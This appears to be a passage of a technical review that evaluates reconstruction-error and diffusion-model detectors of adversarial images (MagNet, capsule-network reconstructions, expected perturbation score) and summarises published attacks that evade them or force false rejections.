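| What the detector looks for | Success in the original evaluation | One loss at a time | Orthogonal steps |
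|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activations that match a planted "honeypot" pattern | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Unusual activations in the classifier's later layers | At most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Predictions that change when the image is transformed | At most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Unusual differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | Not tested | 98.8% |

With a limit of 0.031 per pixel value, every tested combination succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. These detectors had looked strong in their original evaluations mainly because the attacks used there were weak. The second row shows that orthogonal steps are not always the better choice, and Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying the method without studying the defence.

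Attacks can avoid a badly weighted sum in other ways. Carlini and Wagner attacked the MagNet defence with a detector loss that becomes zero once the error is below the cut-off, so the search stops lowering an error that is already small enough. For a detector that was itself a neural network, they merged the classifier and detector into a single classifier with one extra class, "adversarial", which has the highest output exactly when the detector would reject the image. An ordinary attack on the merged classifier then has to fool both networks. It succeeded on every MNIST image, with an average perturbation of 2.31 instead of 2.05.

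A method that works against many detectors could fail against Spigler's. Tramèr and colleagues often changed an image until its internal features matched those of a clean image from another class. In one case, this fooled the classifier every time, and a detector based on the classifier's outputs caught only 17% of the images. In Spigler's network, the decoder and the classifier share a code. If an image of a 4 had exactly the code of a 9, the decoder would draw the 9, and the residual would be long. The attacker needs a code that the classifier labels as a 9 but the decoder still draws as a 4. This is an advantage of sharing the encoder, though it may be small if a slight change in the code changes the label.

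### Spigler's attack on the score itself

Spigler also attacked the score directly. The fooling generator was the same as in the earlier test, but its loss used the class probability multiplied by the confidence score. At the 99% threshold on MNIST, the generator never fooled COOL, and it fooled the autoencoder model in 1% of trials, after an average of 5,470.8 updates.

The fooling rates don't support Spigler's conclusion that the autoencoder model "significantly outperforms the other models" even under direct attack. The autoencoder model did keep more thresholded accuracy than COOL at this threshold, but that is a different advantage. The results don't show that COOL is safer, either. If this test also had 200 trials per model, the difference is two successful attacks against none, which could easily be chance.

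COOL's result is also suspicious because the generator succeeded in 4.5% of trials when it ignored COOL's confidence calculation, but never succeeded at the same threshold when it targeted that calculation. Tramèr and colleagues treat an adaptive attack that does no better than an oblivious one as a warning sign, because an attacker with more information can always use the weaker attack. The direct attack on COOL probably failed to optimise its loss. One possible cause is that COOL multiplies ten outputs. If each were 0.00001, the rescaled product would be 10⁻⁴⁰, below the range that standard 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision, so the gradient could easily be lost.

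The attack on the autoencoder model also had a poorly balanced loss. Taking the logarithm of Spigler's product gives

−log(c(x) · pₜ(x)) = −log pₜ(x) + (α/D) ‖r(x) − x‖ + β max(γ(x), 0)

This loss is a weighted sum, and the defender's choice of α sets the weight on the residual. With α = 3, the weight is 3/784, or about 0.004. The generator probably starts with greyish static, and a uniformly grey image is a distance of 14 from any black-and-white one. A residual of 14 adds only 0.05 to the loss, compared with 2.3 for a class probability of 10%. Early updates therefore serve almost entirely to fool the classifier. But the whole loss has to fall to 0.01 to pass the threshold, so the generator then has to reduce the residual using a very small gradient. A real attacker could choose a larger weight.

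The generator has only one layer, but it can draw any image because its random input stays fixed during a trial and each output pixel has its own 784 weights. It can therefore adjust every pixel independently, much like gradient descent on the pixels themselves. The attack's weakness is its search, which starts from static in each trial and runs once, with at most 10,000 updates and a learning rate of 0.00001. The sigmoid also slows the search near black, where most pixels of a digit should end up. A given change to the sigmoid's input moves a pixel at 0.05 only about a fifth as far as one at 0.5. The successful trials took more than half of the permitted updates on average, so a longer search might well have succeeded more often.

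The genuine digits are the strongest evidence that the search was weak. At this threshold, the model accepted and correctly labelled 96.8% of the MNIST test images. The generator could have drawn any of these, and each would have met the search's goal of a high scaled probability for the chosen class, but it produced an accepted image in only 1% of trials. Its failures therefore can't show that accepted fooling images are rare, because it also missed thousands of genuine images that the model accepts.

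Spigler's other direct test supports the same conclusion. With a strong penalty on the autoencoder model's weights, the generator succeeded in every trial, after 6,500.3 updates on average. But the images closely resembled real digits, so Spigler did not count them as fooling. This is encouraging for the score, because lowering the loss led the generator to produce digits instead of static. It also suggests that the 1% rate for the ordinary model was low because the gradients were hard to follow. However, the penalty lowers thresholded accuracy to 87.84%.

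A better test for fooling images would try several weights, learning rates and starting points. It could also search over the autoencoder's codes, as Bouman and Heskes did when they found non-digits with far lower reconstruction errors than any training image. The decoder can produce every image in such a search, so the attacker starts much closer to a small residual than with static. Bouman and Heskes didn't use a denoising autoencoder or check how a classifier would label the images, but an attacker could add the classifier's loss to the same search.

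None of Spigler's direct tests started from a genuine digit, the natural starting point for adversarial examples. A genuine digit's residual is usually within the limit already, so the attacker doesn't have to bring it down, which was the hardest part of the generator's task. The attacker only has to keep the residual within the limit while changing the predicted label.

### Forcing the system to refuse genuine inputs

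An attacker can also raise the error of a genuine image so that the system refuses it. The classifier's label may stay correct, but the user doesn't receive it. Someone might do this to make a service unusable or to overload the people who check rejected inputs.

Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, tested attacks in both directions on ordinary autoencoders, each trained on a single class. They used gradient steps to raise the reconstruction error of images from the known class and lower that of images from the other classes. They limited the change to each pixel to about 0.1 on MNIST and about 0.06 on Fashion-MNIST. The table gives the area under the curve, as in the earlier one-class test.

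| Images the attacker changes | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.964 | 0.892 |
| Unfamiliar images, to lower their error | 0.939 | 0.788 |
| Familiar images, to raise their error | 0.167 | 0.284 |
| Both | 0.051 | 0.088 |

Attacks that raised the error of familiar images did far more damage than attacks that lowered the error of unfamiliar ones. This makes sense for an autoencoder, because almost any perturbation it removes adds to the error. To lower the error of an unfamiliar digit, an attack has to turn it into something the network can redraw while changing each pixel only slightly. This difference offers little protection against adversarial examples, which start as familiar images and already have small errors.

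The attack should also measure the reconstruction error as the detector does, against the perturbed image, because the detector never receives the clean one. When Lo and colleagues compared the reconstruction with the clean image instead, the area under the curve on MNIST fell only to 0.106, compared with 0.051 when they used the perturbed image.

An attacker can make a denoising autoencoder's score trigger a rejection with a much smaller perturbation than random noise would need. In the earlier example of camera noise, the clean digit had a residual of 2.5 and the limit was 4.13. Random noise is nearly at right angles to the existing residual, so it had to be about 3.3 long to cause a rejection. If the network again removes everything added to the digit, an attacker who lines up the perturbation with the residual needs a length of only 1.63. With the stricter limit of 2.63, a length of 0.13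 would be enough.

Spigler's product rule also lets an attacker force a rejection through the classifier. The undefended network's label must change somewhere on the straight line from a genuine image to any adversarial example that fools it. At that point two classes are tied, so neither can have a probability above 0.5. Multiplying by the confidence score can only lower this probability, so the system rejects the image at any threshold above 0.5. With such a threshold, forcing a rejection never takes a larger perturbation than fooling the same classifier without the defence, and usually takes a smaller one. A percentile rule on the reconstruction error alone doesn't have this weakness.

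An attack that causes genuine images to be rejected doesn't raise the undetected rate, because the system accepts no wrong label. To measure the attack's effect, a defender would have to compute the false rejection rate on genuine images that an attacker has perturbed, as well as on clean ones.

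## Has reconstruction error caught small adversarial perturbations?

Reconstruction error has caught small adversarial perturbations reliably only on simple images, and mostly when the attacker didn't take it into account. Spigler didn't test adversarial examples made from genuine digits, so the evidence comes from related systems. Most of those systems' autoencoders were trained with little or no Gaussian noise, so their residuals may not follow the gradient of the log-density. But nearly all of the systems, like Spigler's, reject an image when its residual is too large.

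### Cleaning images before classification

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, used a denoising autoencoder to clean adversarial images, without rejecting any. They attacked four MNIST classifiers, which raised the error rates from at most 2% to over 99%. When they passed the attacked images through an autoencoder trained with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, the error rates fell to between 4.9% and 11.5%. Training with more noise (σ = 0.5) worked less well, with error rates between 10.0% and 16.3%.

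These attacks targeted the classifier alone. An attacker can also compute gradients through the autoencoder and classifier together, because the two form one longer network. When Gu and Rigazio attacked such combined networks, they needed smaller perturbations than they had against the classifier alone.

| Classifier | Average distortion, classifier alone | Average distortion, with an autoencoder in front |
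|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Built on an autoencoder's code | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.038 |

The paper defines distortion as the mean squared change per pixel, but its reported figures look more like the square root of that. If so, the average L2 norm of the perturbations against the convolutional network fell from about 2.7 to about 1.1.

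The autoencoders in the table had trained on adversarial examples. Gu and Rigazio report the same weakness for the denoising autoencoder but give no figures. They suggest that an autoencoder has blind spots because its training doesn't take the classifier's task into account. They didn't measure reconstruction errors, so their test doesn't show whether a threshold would have caught the new examples. As a remedy, they trained the classifier with a penalty on each layer's sensitivity to its input. This raised the average distortion by 8% to 27%, but the attack still succeeded every time.

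### MagNet's detectors and reformer

MagNet adds a rejection step before this kind of cleaning. Its detectors reject images with a large reconstruction error, and its reformer cleans the rest.

The autoencoders have only three filters in each hidden layer. Meng trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.025, an eighth of the level Spigler used on MNIST. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this noise has a typical L2 size of 1.4. Meng trained one of the MNIST autoencoders without noise. Like the CIFAR-10 autoencoder, it processes the image at full resolution throughout, so its design does little to stop it from copying its input.

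On CIFAR-10, Meng added two detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities for an image with its probabilities for the reconstruction. They reject the image if the probabilities differ too much, even if the reconstruction is close to the original. When the classifier is almost certain, both sets of probabilities can be nearly identical, so the detectors first divide the inputs to the softmax by 10 or 40 to make differences easier to measure.

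Meng tested MagNet against ten oblivious attack settings on each dataset. The undetected rate is the share of adversarial examples that MagNet neither rejected nor labelled correctly. On MNIST, this rate was below 1% for nine settings and 8% for the tenth, an attack that changes as few pixels as possible. On CIFAR-10, it ranged from 0% to 23.7%. MagNet lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

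The nine successes in ten MNIST settings are less impressive than they sound, because in six of the ten the attack was so weak that the undefended classifier still labelled at least 72% of the images correctly. The other four settings are better evidence, because the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 19.1% or less.

Meng also varied how confidently the attack made the classifier choose the wrong label. On CIFAR-10, the reformer worked best at low confidence, where perturbations are small, and the detectors at high confidence. At confidence levels in between, the reformer was already failing and the detectors were not yet effective, but MagNet still handled more than 80% of the examples.

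### The grey-box claim

MagNet had no defence against a white-box attacker. When Meng attacked the classifier through a known reformer, accuracy fell to nearly zero. Meng therefore claims security only against a grey-box attacker.

The claim relies on the defender picking an autoencoder at random for each session or image, from several trained with a penalty on similarity between them. Meng compares this to cryptography, where an attacker may know the cipher but not the secret key.

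To test the idea, Meng trained eight autoencoders for CIFAR-10 and optimised adversarial examples against one at a time. MagNet's accuracy was at most 0.1% when it used the targeted autoencoder and between 90.5% and 94.1% when it used a different one. With a random choice among all eight, accuracy was about 81%, as we would expect if the attacker guesses correctly one time in eight.

This was a weak grey-box attack. The attacker prepared for only one autoencoder, although someone who knows the design could train many. The attack also stopped as soon as the wrong label scored highest, so a slightly different reconstruction could easily restore the correct label. Meng removed the detectors for this test because the attack could not handle them, so the test did not measure whether a grey-box attacker could keep the reconstruction error low.

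Carlini and Wagner ran a stronger version of the attack against the complete defence. They trained 32 autoencoders, separate from the defender's 16, and searched for images that worked against all 32 at once. The classifier had to give the target label to the output of each of their reformers, with a margin over every other label. The images also had to pass each of their detectors, which they set to reject 1% of clean images instead of MagNet's 0.1% so that the images would be more likely to pass detectors not used in the search.

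| Dataset | Success against MagNet | Mean L2 size, no defence | Mean L2 size, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack used larger perturbations against MagNet than against an undefended network, by 37% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10, but they were still small. The CIFAR-10 perturbations had an L2 norm of about 0.45, which would change each value by only 0.008 if spread evenly over the image. That is about a third of the norm of the noise used to train MagNet. Smaller perturbations would probably have worked too, because Carlini and Wagner did not tune the attack's settings and aimed for randomly chosen wrong labels, which is harder than causing any error.

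The comparison with secret keys fails because autoencoders trained on the same data are similar. An almost correct key is normally useless for decrypting a message, but an image that passes 32 autoencoders probably does so because of a weakness they share, and another autoencoder with the same design is likely to have it too. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone who claims grey-box security should test it with attacks built on a copy of the defence.

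One limitation is that Carlini and Wagner trained their own version of MagNet. They used the published code for MNIST but had to write the CIFAR-10 version from the description in the MagNet paper.

### The L1 attack that ignored MagNet

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, got past MagNet with an oblivious attack. They optimised images against the undefended classifier and then showed them to the same classifier behind MagNet. Their attack minimises

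c · f(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖₂² + β‖x′ − x‖₁

where f(x′) is low when the classifier makes a mistake. The last term is the L1 size of the perturbation, or the sum of the absolute pixel changes. With β = 0, this is the L2 attack that Carlini and Wagner built on.

The L1 term favours large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many. Changing 100 pixels by 0.1 each gives the same squared L2 size as changing one pixel by 1, but ten times the L1 size. After each gradient step, the attack sets any pixel change smaller than β to zero and reduces the others by β.

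On MNIST, the best version of this attack got 90.2% of its examples past MagNet, compared with 10% for the L2 attack. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 79.8% and 52%. There was already a sign of this weakness in Meng's results, where the MNIST attack with the highest undetected rate was the one that changed the fewest pixels.

These figures understate MagNet's performance for two reasons. First, Lu and colleagues trained their own copy of MagNet and could not reproduce the original results. Their copy was probably weaker, because the L2 attack succeeded 52% of the time on CIFAR-10, far above the maximum of 20% that Meng found for it. Second, they report the highest success rate across many confidence levels and values of β, but an attacker who didn't know about MagNet could not tell which settings would work best against it. Their reported perturbation sizes are also unreliable, because several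 L1 sizes are smaller than the L2 sizes for the same attack, which is impossible.

Lu and colleagues then tried to strengthen MagNet on MNIST by widening the autoencoders from 3 filters per layer to 256, adding the two detectors that compare class probabilities, or doing both.

| MagNet on MNIST | Best success of the L1 attack | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 90.2% | 99.13% |
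| Wider autoencoders | 94.3% | 99.24% |
| Probability detectors added | 55.6% | 97.75% |
| Both changes | 66.3% | 97.55% |

Wider autoencoders improved the defence against the L2 attack but made the L1 attack slightly more successful. On CIFAR-10, they raised the L1 attack's best success rate from 79.8% to 93.7%. This may be because a wider network reproduces its input more faithfully, including the perturbation. That would reduce the reconstruction error and let the reformer pass more of the perturbation to the classifier. A more accurate autoencoder is therefore not always a better detector. The probability detectors helped more than the wider autoencoders, but they made MagNet reject or mislabel more genuine digits.

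### Reconstructing from the predicted class

An adversarial image of a 4 that the classifier labels 9 would be easier to catch if the autoencoder had to redraw it as a 9. Frosst, Sabour and Hinton built a detector on this idea in *DARCCC* (2018), and Qin, Frosst and colleagues tested it more thoroughly in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019).

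Both studies used capsule networks, which output a vector for each class instead of a single number. The vector's length gives the network's confidence in the class, and its direction describes the object's appearance, such as the slant of a digit. The decoder reconstructs the image from one class's vector, with the others set to zero. In training, it receives the vector of the correct class, so it learns to draw 9s from the "9" vector. At test time, it receives the vector of the predicted class.

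This makes the attacker's task harder than in Spigler's network, where the decoder reads the whole code. To get a 4 accepted as a 9, the attacker must produce a "9" vector that the decoder reconstructs as a 4. Training doesn't rule this out, although the decoder is never trained to do it.

Qin and colleagues compared the capsule network with two ordinary convolutional networks. One had a decoder that read the whole last hidden layer. The other divided that layer into a group of units for each class, and its decoder read only the predicted class's group. For each network, they set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of reconstruction errors on clean images, which meant rejecting 5% of clean images, far more than MagNet's limit of 0.2% on MNIST. With a cut-off as lenient as MagNet's, all the undetected rates below would be at least as high.

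The table gives undetected rates for white-box attacks that targeted a randomly chosen wrong label. SVHN is a set of small colour photographs of house numbers. "Plain" is the convolutional network whose decoder takes the whole layer as input.

| Dataset and network | Projected gradient descent | L2 attack | Reconstructive Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, capsule | 0% | 2% | 33.7% |
| MNIST, plain | 0% | 47% | 71.2% |
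| Fashion-MNIST, capsule | 10% | 26% | 29.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, plain | 19% | 81% | 88.4% |
| SVHN, capsule | 46% | 90% | 79.2% |
| SVHN, plain | 86% | 94% | 99.3% |

The first two attacks were not designed to evade the detector. On MNIST, the detector caught every successful example from projected gradient descent, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3. Changing every pixel by that much gives a perturbation with an L2 size of 8.4, larger than Spigler's training noise. The L2 attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, and nearly half of its examples passed the plain network's detector. The zeros in the table are therefore evidence only that the detector catches large perturbations.

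Reconstructing from the predicted class helped against these small perturbations on MNIST. The convolutional network with a group of units per class had an undetected rate of 8% for the L2 attack, compared with 47% for the plain network. But on SVHN, all three networks had undetected rates of at least 90%. Qin and colleagues suggest that L2 distance is a poorer guide to how similar two images look for colour photographs than for MNIST digits.

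They also tested the networks on MNIST images with 17 kinds of ordinary corruption, such as blur, fog and stray lines. With the capsule network, at most 4.1% of the images were both mislabelled and accepted. The plain network did much worse on low-contrast images, where the figure was 49.4%. These figures don't count images that were labelled correctly but rejected, so they don't show how often ordinary corruption causes a false rejection.

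### The Reconstructive Attack

Qin and colleagues designed the Reconstructive Attack to defeat their own detector. Each round first changes the image to favour the wrong label, then changes it to reduce the reconstruction error for the class the network now predicts. A setting β divides the step length between the two goals, and they tuned it for every network and dataset. Using two separate steps worked better than adding the two losses together.

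On MNIST, the attack raised the capsule network's undetected rate from 0% to 33.7% and the plain network's from 0% to 71.2%. The convolutional network with a group of units per class had a rate of 68.1%, only slightly better than the plain network's. On SVHN, the two convolutional networks had rates of 97.9% and 99.3%. So against this attack, most of the improvement on these datasets came from the capsule network itself, and little came from restricting what the decoder reads.

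On MNIST, 50.7% of attacks made the capsule network output the target label, and the detector caught about a third of those. On SVHN, 82.0% of attacks succeeded and 79.2% both succeeded and went undetected, so the detector caught only about 3% of the successful ones. The detector rejects 5% of clean images, so on SVHN it was slightly less likely to reject a successful attack than a clean image. The capsule network's lower undetected rate on SVHN came almost entirely from the classifier, which did not output the target label for 18% of attacks.

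These were targeted attacks. With untargeted attacks, which can aim for any wrong label, the capsule network's undetected rate rose to 37.9% on MNIST, 75.5% on Fashion-MNIST and 97.5% on SVHN.

Qin and colleagues also attacked a substitute network with the same design and tested the resulting images on the original. On MNIST, only 1.0% of the targeted Reconstructive Attacks on the capsule network then went undetected. This is encouraging, but MagNet also looked secure when the attacker targeted a single autoencoder. An attack optimised against dozens of substitutes would be a better test.

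### Do the undetected images still look like the original?

Qin and colleagues reply that many of the successful attacks on the capsule network produced images that resembled the target class. If an attacker turns a 4 into something that people would read as a 0, the label "0" is correct and a detector is right to accept the image. Spigler similarly found that an attack on a heavily penalised network produced realistic digits.

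The evidence that attacked images can come to look like the target class was at first only a set of pictures. Frosst and colleagues showed ten random SVHN images after an attack aimed at the label "0", and several looked like zeros. But the attack took 100 steps of 0.01, so it could have moved any pixel across its full range. Qin and colleagues limited the change to about 0.1 per pixel value and showed a random sample of successful, undetected attacks. Many of these also looked like the target, but Qin and colleagues did not count them.

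The reply doesn't explain the 90% undetected rate for the L2 attack on the SVHN capsule network. That attack minimizes the change needed to alter the network's label, without taking reconstruction error into account, so most of its images probably still show the original digit. The reply also doesn't apply to the convolutional networks, where Qin and colleagues say attacked images rarely resembled the target.

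Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, later asked people to label such images. They used a new capsule network that rejects an image for any of three reasons:

- The reconstruction error is above a cut-off.
- The vector of some other class gives a better reconstruction than the vector of the predicted class.
- The network gives the reconstruction a different label from the image.

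Five people labelled each of 1,500 SVHN images. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.063. Participants gave the target label to 69.7% of the attacks that were prepared on a substitute network and passed all three tests, compared with 14.3% of similar attacks on an ordinary convolutional network. This supports the reply for attacks prepared on a substitute network.

For white-box attacks, the kind that produced the earlier study's 79.2% undetected rate, the share that looked like the target was below 69.7%. Even at 69.7%, about 24% of all the attacks in the earlier study would have gone undetected without looking like the target. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different networks and perturbation limits. It is also unclear whether the 69.7% refers to all the images or only to those on which all five people agreed.

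The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues write that attacked photographs did not reliably resemble the target class, although they were harder to recognise than clean ones. The examples they chose to show used a perturbation limit about three times the one in their main tests.

The three tests together detected more attacks on CIFAR-10. With 5% of clean images rejected, a white-box attack that targeted the tests changed the label as intended and went undetected 28.9% of the time, compared with about 98% for attacks designed against two other published detectors. But only 46.8% of the attacks on the three tests changed the label as intended, so about 62% of those successful attacks went undetected.

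The search may also have been weak. The L2 attack has no limit on perturbation size, yet it succeeded in only 78% of cases on this network. Such an attack should always succeed, because it could replace the image with a real picture of the target class. A closely related attack with an added L1 term succeeded every time.

### A stronger attack on capsule networks

Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, found that earlier attacks had made capsule networks look more secure than they were. In these networks, many small capsules each vote for every class. Routing then repeatedly reweights the votes, giving more weight to those that agree. Gu and colleagues suspected that routing makes the gradients less useful to an attacker, so their attack skips it and computes the gradient from an equally weighted average of the votes. The network they attack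 still uses routing when it classifies the resulting images.

On CIFAR-10, a capsule network had 17.3% accuracy under ordinary projected gradient descent and 4.8% under the vote attack. On SVHN, its accuracy was 34.8% and 8.1%, respectively.

Gu and colleagues then combined their method with the Reconstructive Attack on Fashion-MNIST, using the same kinds of network and 5% false rejection rate as Qin and colleagues. They counted any wrong label as a success for the attack.

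| Network and attack | Label changed | Undetected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Capsule, through the routing | 89.7% | 78.2% |
| Capsule, through the votes | 95.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional, decoder reads the predicted class | 96.2% | 81.2% |
| Convolutional, decoder reads the whole layer | 100% | 92.1% |

The capsule network had the lowest undetected rate of the three under the older attack, but under the vote attack its rate was higher than that of the convolutional network with a similar decoder. Part of its earlier advantage on this dataset therefore came from the weakness of the older attack.

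Some of the 86.1% may again be images that now resemble another class, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some undetected examples had changed visibly. But they found no obvious difference in appearance between the images from the two attacks, so the additional successes probably don't come from more visible changes. Gu and colleagues expect even stronger attacks to follow and warn against concluding that capsule networks are robust.

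### Why no fixed threshold works

In *DAFAR*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2021) measured how much the reconstruction errors of clean and attacked images overlap. Like Spigler, they attached a decoder to the classifier's features. They expected a perturbation that changes those features to change the reconstruction too. On MNIST, adversarial changes of 0.3 per pixel moved the features by an average distance of 96 to 103, while random noise of the same strength moved them by 36.

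Stronger attacks produced larger reconstruction errors, but Liu and colleagues found no fixed threshold that perfectly separated clean images from attacked ones, especially when the attacks were weak. On CIFAR-10, the errors for weak attacks overlapped with those for clean images.

We should expect this overlap even with a good autoencoder, because clean images differ in how well they reconstruct. Suppose the cut-off is 3.5 and the autoencoder completely removes a perturbation of length 1.64 that is at right angles to the clean image's residual. A digit with a clean residual of 2 then has a residual of 2.6 and passes. Catching it would require a cut-off below 2.6, which would also reject every clean digit with a residual between 2.6 and 3.5.

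Liu and colleagues' first remedy was a second autoencoder, trained on the residuals of clean images, which rejects an image if its residual has an unusual pattern, even if the residual isn't especially large. With it, the system detected every adversarial example from a one-step gradient attack on MNIST while rejecting 0.16% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, it rejected 3.49% of clean images and still missed some of the weakest attacks. Their second remedy was to give the classifier the reconstruction instead of the original image, as MagNet's reformer does. Together, the two remedies brought accuracy close to 100% on a mixture of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly.

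Liu and colleagues call their main attacker "gray-box", but this attacker doesn't know that the defence exists, so the attacks are oblivious. They also define an attacker who knows the whole defence but report no such attack. That attacker could compute gradients through the decoder, the second autoencoder and the classifier together, much as Carlini and Wagner did with their copies of MagNet.

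## Do diffusion models give a more reliable score?

Detectors built on diffusion models have separated clean photographs from adversarial ones almost perfectly when the attacker wasn't trying to evade the detector. Most of the autoencoders in the previous section couldn't do this on colour photographs. But the length of the residual, which Spigler's score uses, accounts for only part of this improvement, and the few attacks aimed at these detectors were weak or had a different goal.

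### One denoiser for many noise levels

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps. This requires a denoiser that works at every noise level, from barely visible to overwhelming. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, summarise the usual training procedure. It takes a clean image x, a timestep t (usually from 1 to 1,000) and Gaussian noise ε of standard deviation 1, and mixes them:

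xₜ = a·x + s·ε,  with a² + s² = 1

As t increases, a falls towards 0 and s rises towards 1. The network receives xₜ and t and predicts the noise ε as ε̂. Training minimises the average of ‖ε − ε̂‖².

A diffusion model predicts the noise ε in xₜ = ax + sε, which is a denoising autoencoder's task in different units. Dividing xₜ by a gives an ordinary noisy image, x + σε, where σ = s/a. Subtracting the predicted noise, σε̂, gives the reconstruction, so the residual is −σε̂. Dividing the residual by σ² gives the log-density gradient of the blurred data, −ε̂/σ. One network therefore supplies the residual at a thousand noise levels. It should also be a much better model of images than MagNet's small autoencoders, because it can generate realistic photographs.

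At a single noise level, the gradient and the residual differ only by the constant factor σ², so thresholding the length of one is equivalent to thresholding the length of the other.

### Detection by gradient length

Rohrer (2019) proposed this rule for an ordinary denoising autoencoder in *Adversarial detection using denoising autoencoder*. The detector estimates the log-density gradient from the reconstruction and rejects the image if the gradient is too large. The abstract reports better detection than an existing method, but gives no figures and doesn't describe the attacker.

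Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, applied the rule to a network trained on CIFAR-10 at 232 noise levels, from σ = 0.008 to σ = 50. The noise level isn't an input to the network, so the network has to estimate it from the image. Its output is the residual divided by σ. Yoon and colleagues treated an image as attacked if the length of this output exceeded 25. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 0.03.

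Attacked images usually gave longer output vectors than clean ones, but a joint attack removed this difference. Half of each step in that attack is meant to fool the classifier, and the other half moves the image in the direction of the network's output, towards denser data. It was the only attack tested that was designed to shorten these vectors directly.

The threshold probably also catches harmless noise. If the network recovered all the Gaussian noise in an image, its output would have a length of about √3,072, or 55, whether the noise was faint or strong. Yoon and colleagues' tests on corrupted photographs support this. Their system uses strong noise to clean every image it flags. On images with Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 84.86% with the detector and 84.87% when it used strong noise on every image, so the detector probably flagged nearly all of them. A system that rejects flagged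 images would wrongly reject these.

### Why one noise level is not enough

The length of a single gradient is very sensitive to the noise level. Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured this on ImageNet photographs with a simple one-step attack (*Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, 2023). The table below gives the area under the curve. The noise levels are approximate and assume the usual schedule, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

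| Timestep | Noise level σ | Length of one gradient | Length of the average gradient | Average gradient compared with clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.479 | 0.225 | 0.511 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.717 | 0.437 | 0.566 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.853 | 0.622 | 0.691 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.883 | 0.748 | 0.992 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.731 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.596 | 0.819 | 0.993 |

For one gradient, the best timestep in the table is 20. At timestep 100, detection is only slightly better than chance.

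The earlier formula for Gaussian data suggests why too much noise is harmful. If an image is a distance d from the centre of the data in a direction where the data have thickness w, the gradient in that direction has length d/(w² + σ²). Suppose a perturbation moves an image by 0.1 in a direction where w = 0.01, and the image also differs harmlessly from the centre by 1 in a direction where w = 1. At σ = 0.04, the perturbation contributes about 59 to the gradient and the harmless difference contributes 1. At σ = 0.5, they contribute 0.4 and 0.8, so ordinary variation between images outweighs the perturbation.

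In this formula, less noise is always better, so it can't explain the poor results at timestep 1. A likely cause is that training with so little noise covers too small a region around each photograph to include its perturbed versions.

### The expected perturbation score

To avoid relying on one noise level, Zhang and colleagues average the gradient over many. They call the result the expected perturbation score, although it is a log-density gradient and not a confidence score:

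S(x) = average over t from 0 to T of ∇log pₜ(x)

Here pₜ is the density of images at timestep t. In practice, they add noise to the image at each timestep, run the diffusion model on each noisy copy and average the resulting gradients. They use T = 20 for CIFAR-10 and T = 50 for ImageNet.

S(x) has as many numbers as the image. The simplest detector uses only its length. The full detector compares S(x) with the average gradients of a set of clean images, so it can also use the direction. The comparison uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and part of this kernel is a neural network. If k is the kernel, the detector computes

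average of k(S(xᵢ), S(xⱼ)) − 2 · average of k(S(xᵢ), S(x)) + k(S(x), S(x))

where xᵢ and xⱼ are clean images and x is the image under test. This quantity is a squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of samples. It is large if S(x) is unlike the clean images' gradients.

Zhang and colleagues tested three detectors against 12 attacks. The table shows the range of areas under the curve across the attacks, and its first column lists how much the attackers were allowed to change an input.

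| Dataset and limit | Length of one gradient | Length of the average gradient | Full comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 0.967–1.000 | 0.988–1.000 | 0.999–1.000 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 0.676–0.983 | 0.717–0.999 | 1.000 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.520–0.565 | 0.546–0.694 | 0.955–1.000 |

With the smallest changes on ImageNet, the length of the gradient is a poor detector even after averaging. The full comparison still works well, but unlike Spigler's score, it was trained on adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues trained its kernel on 20,000 of them, from two versions of a one-step attack, along with 10,000 clean images. The detector therefore learned what the gradients of attacked images look like, and this carried over to the other ten attacks. The diffusion model was still essential, since the same kind of comparison on raw pixels gave an area under the curve of only about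 0.71.

A better image model thus made the residual more informative, but the residual's length alone was still unreliable on large photographs. Replacing Spigler's autoencoder with a diffusion model and keeping the rest of the score would give only part of the benefit.

Averaging also doesn't remove the need to choose a noise level. In the earlier table, the full comparison is close to useless at T = 5 and nearly perfect at T = 20, although Zhang and colleagues call their method insensitive to T. Beyond T = 20, it stays reliable over a wide range. On CIFAR-10, its area under the curve was still 0.987 at T = 1,000, compared with 0.514 for a single gradient at that timestep.

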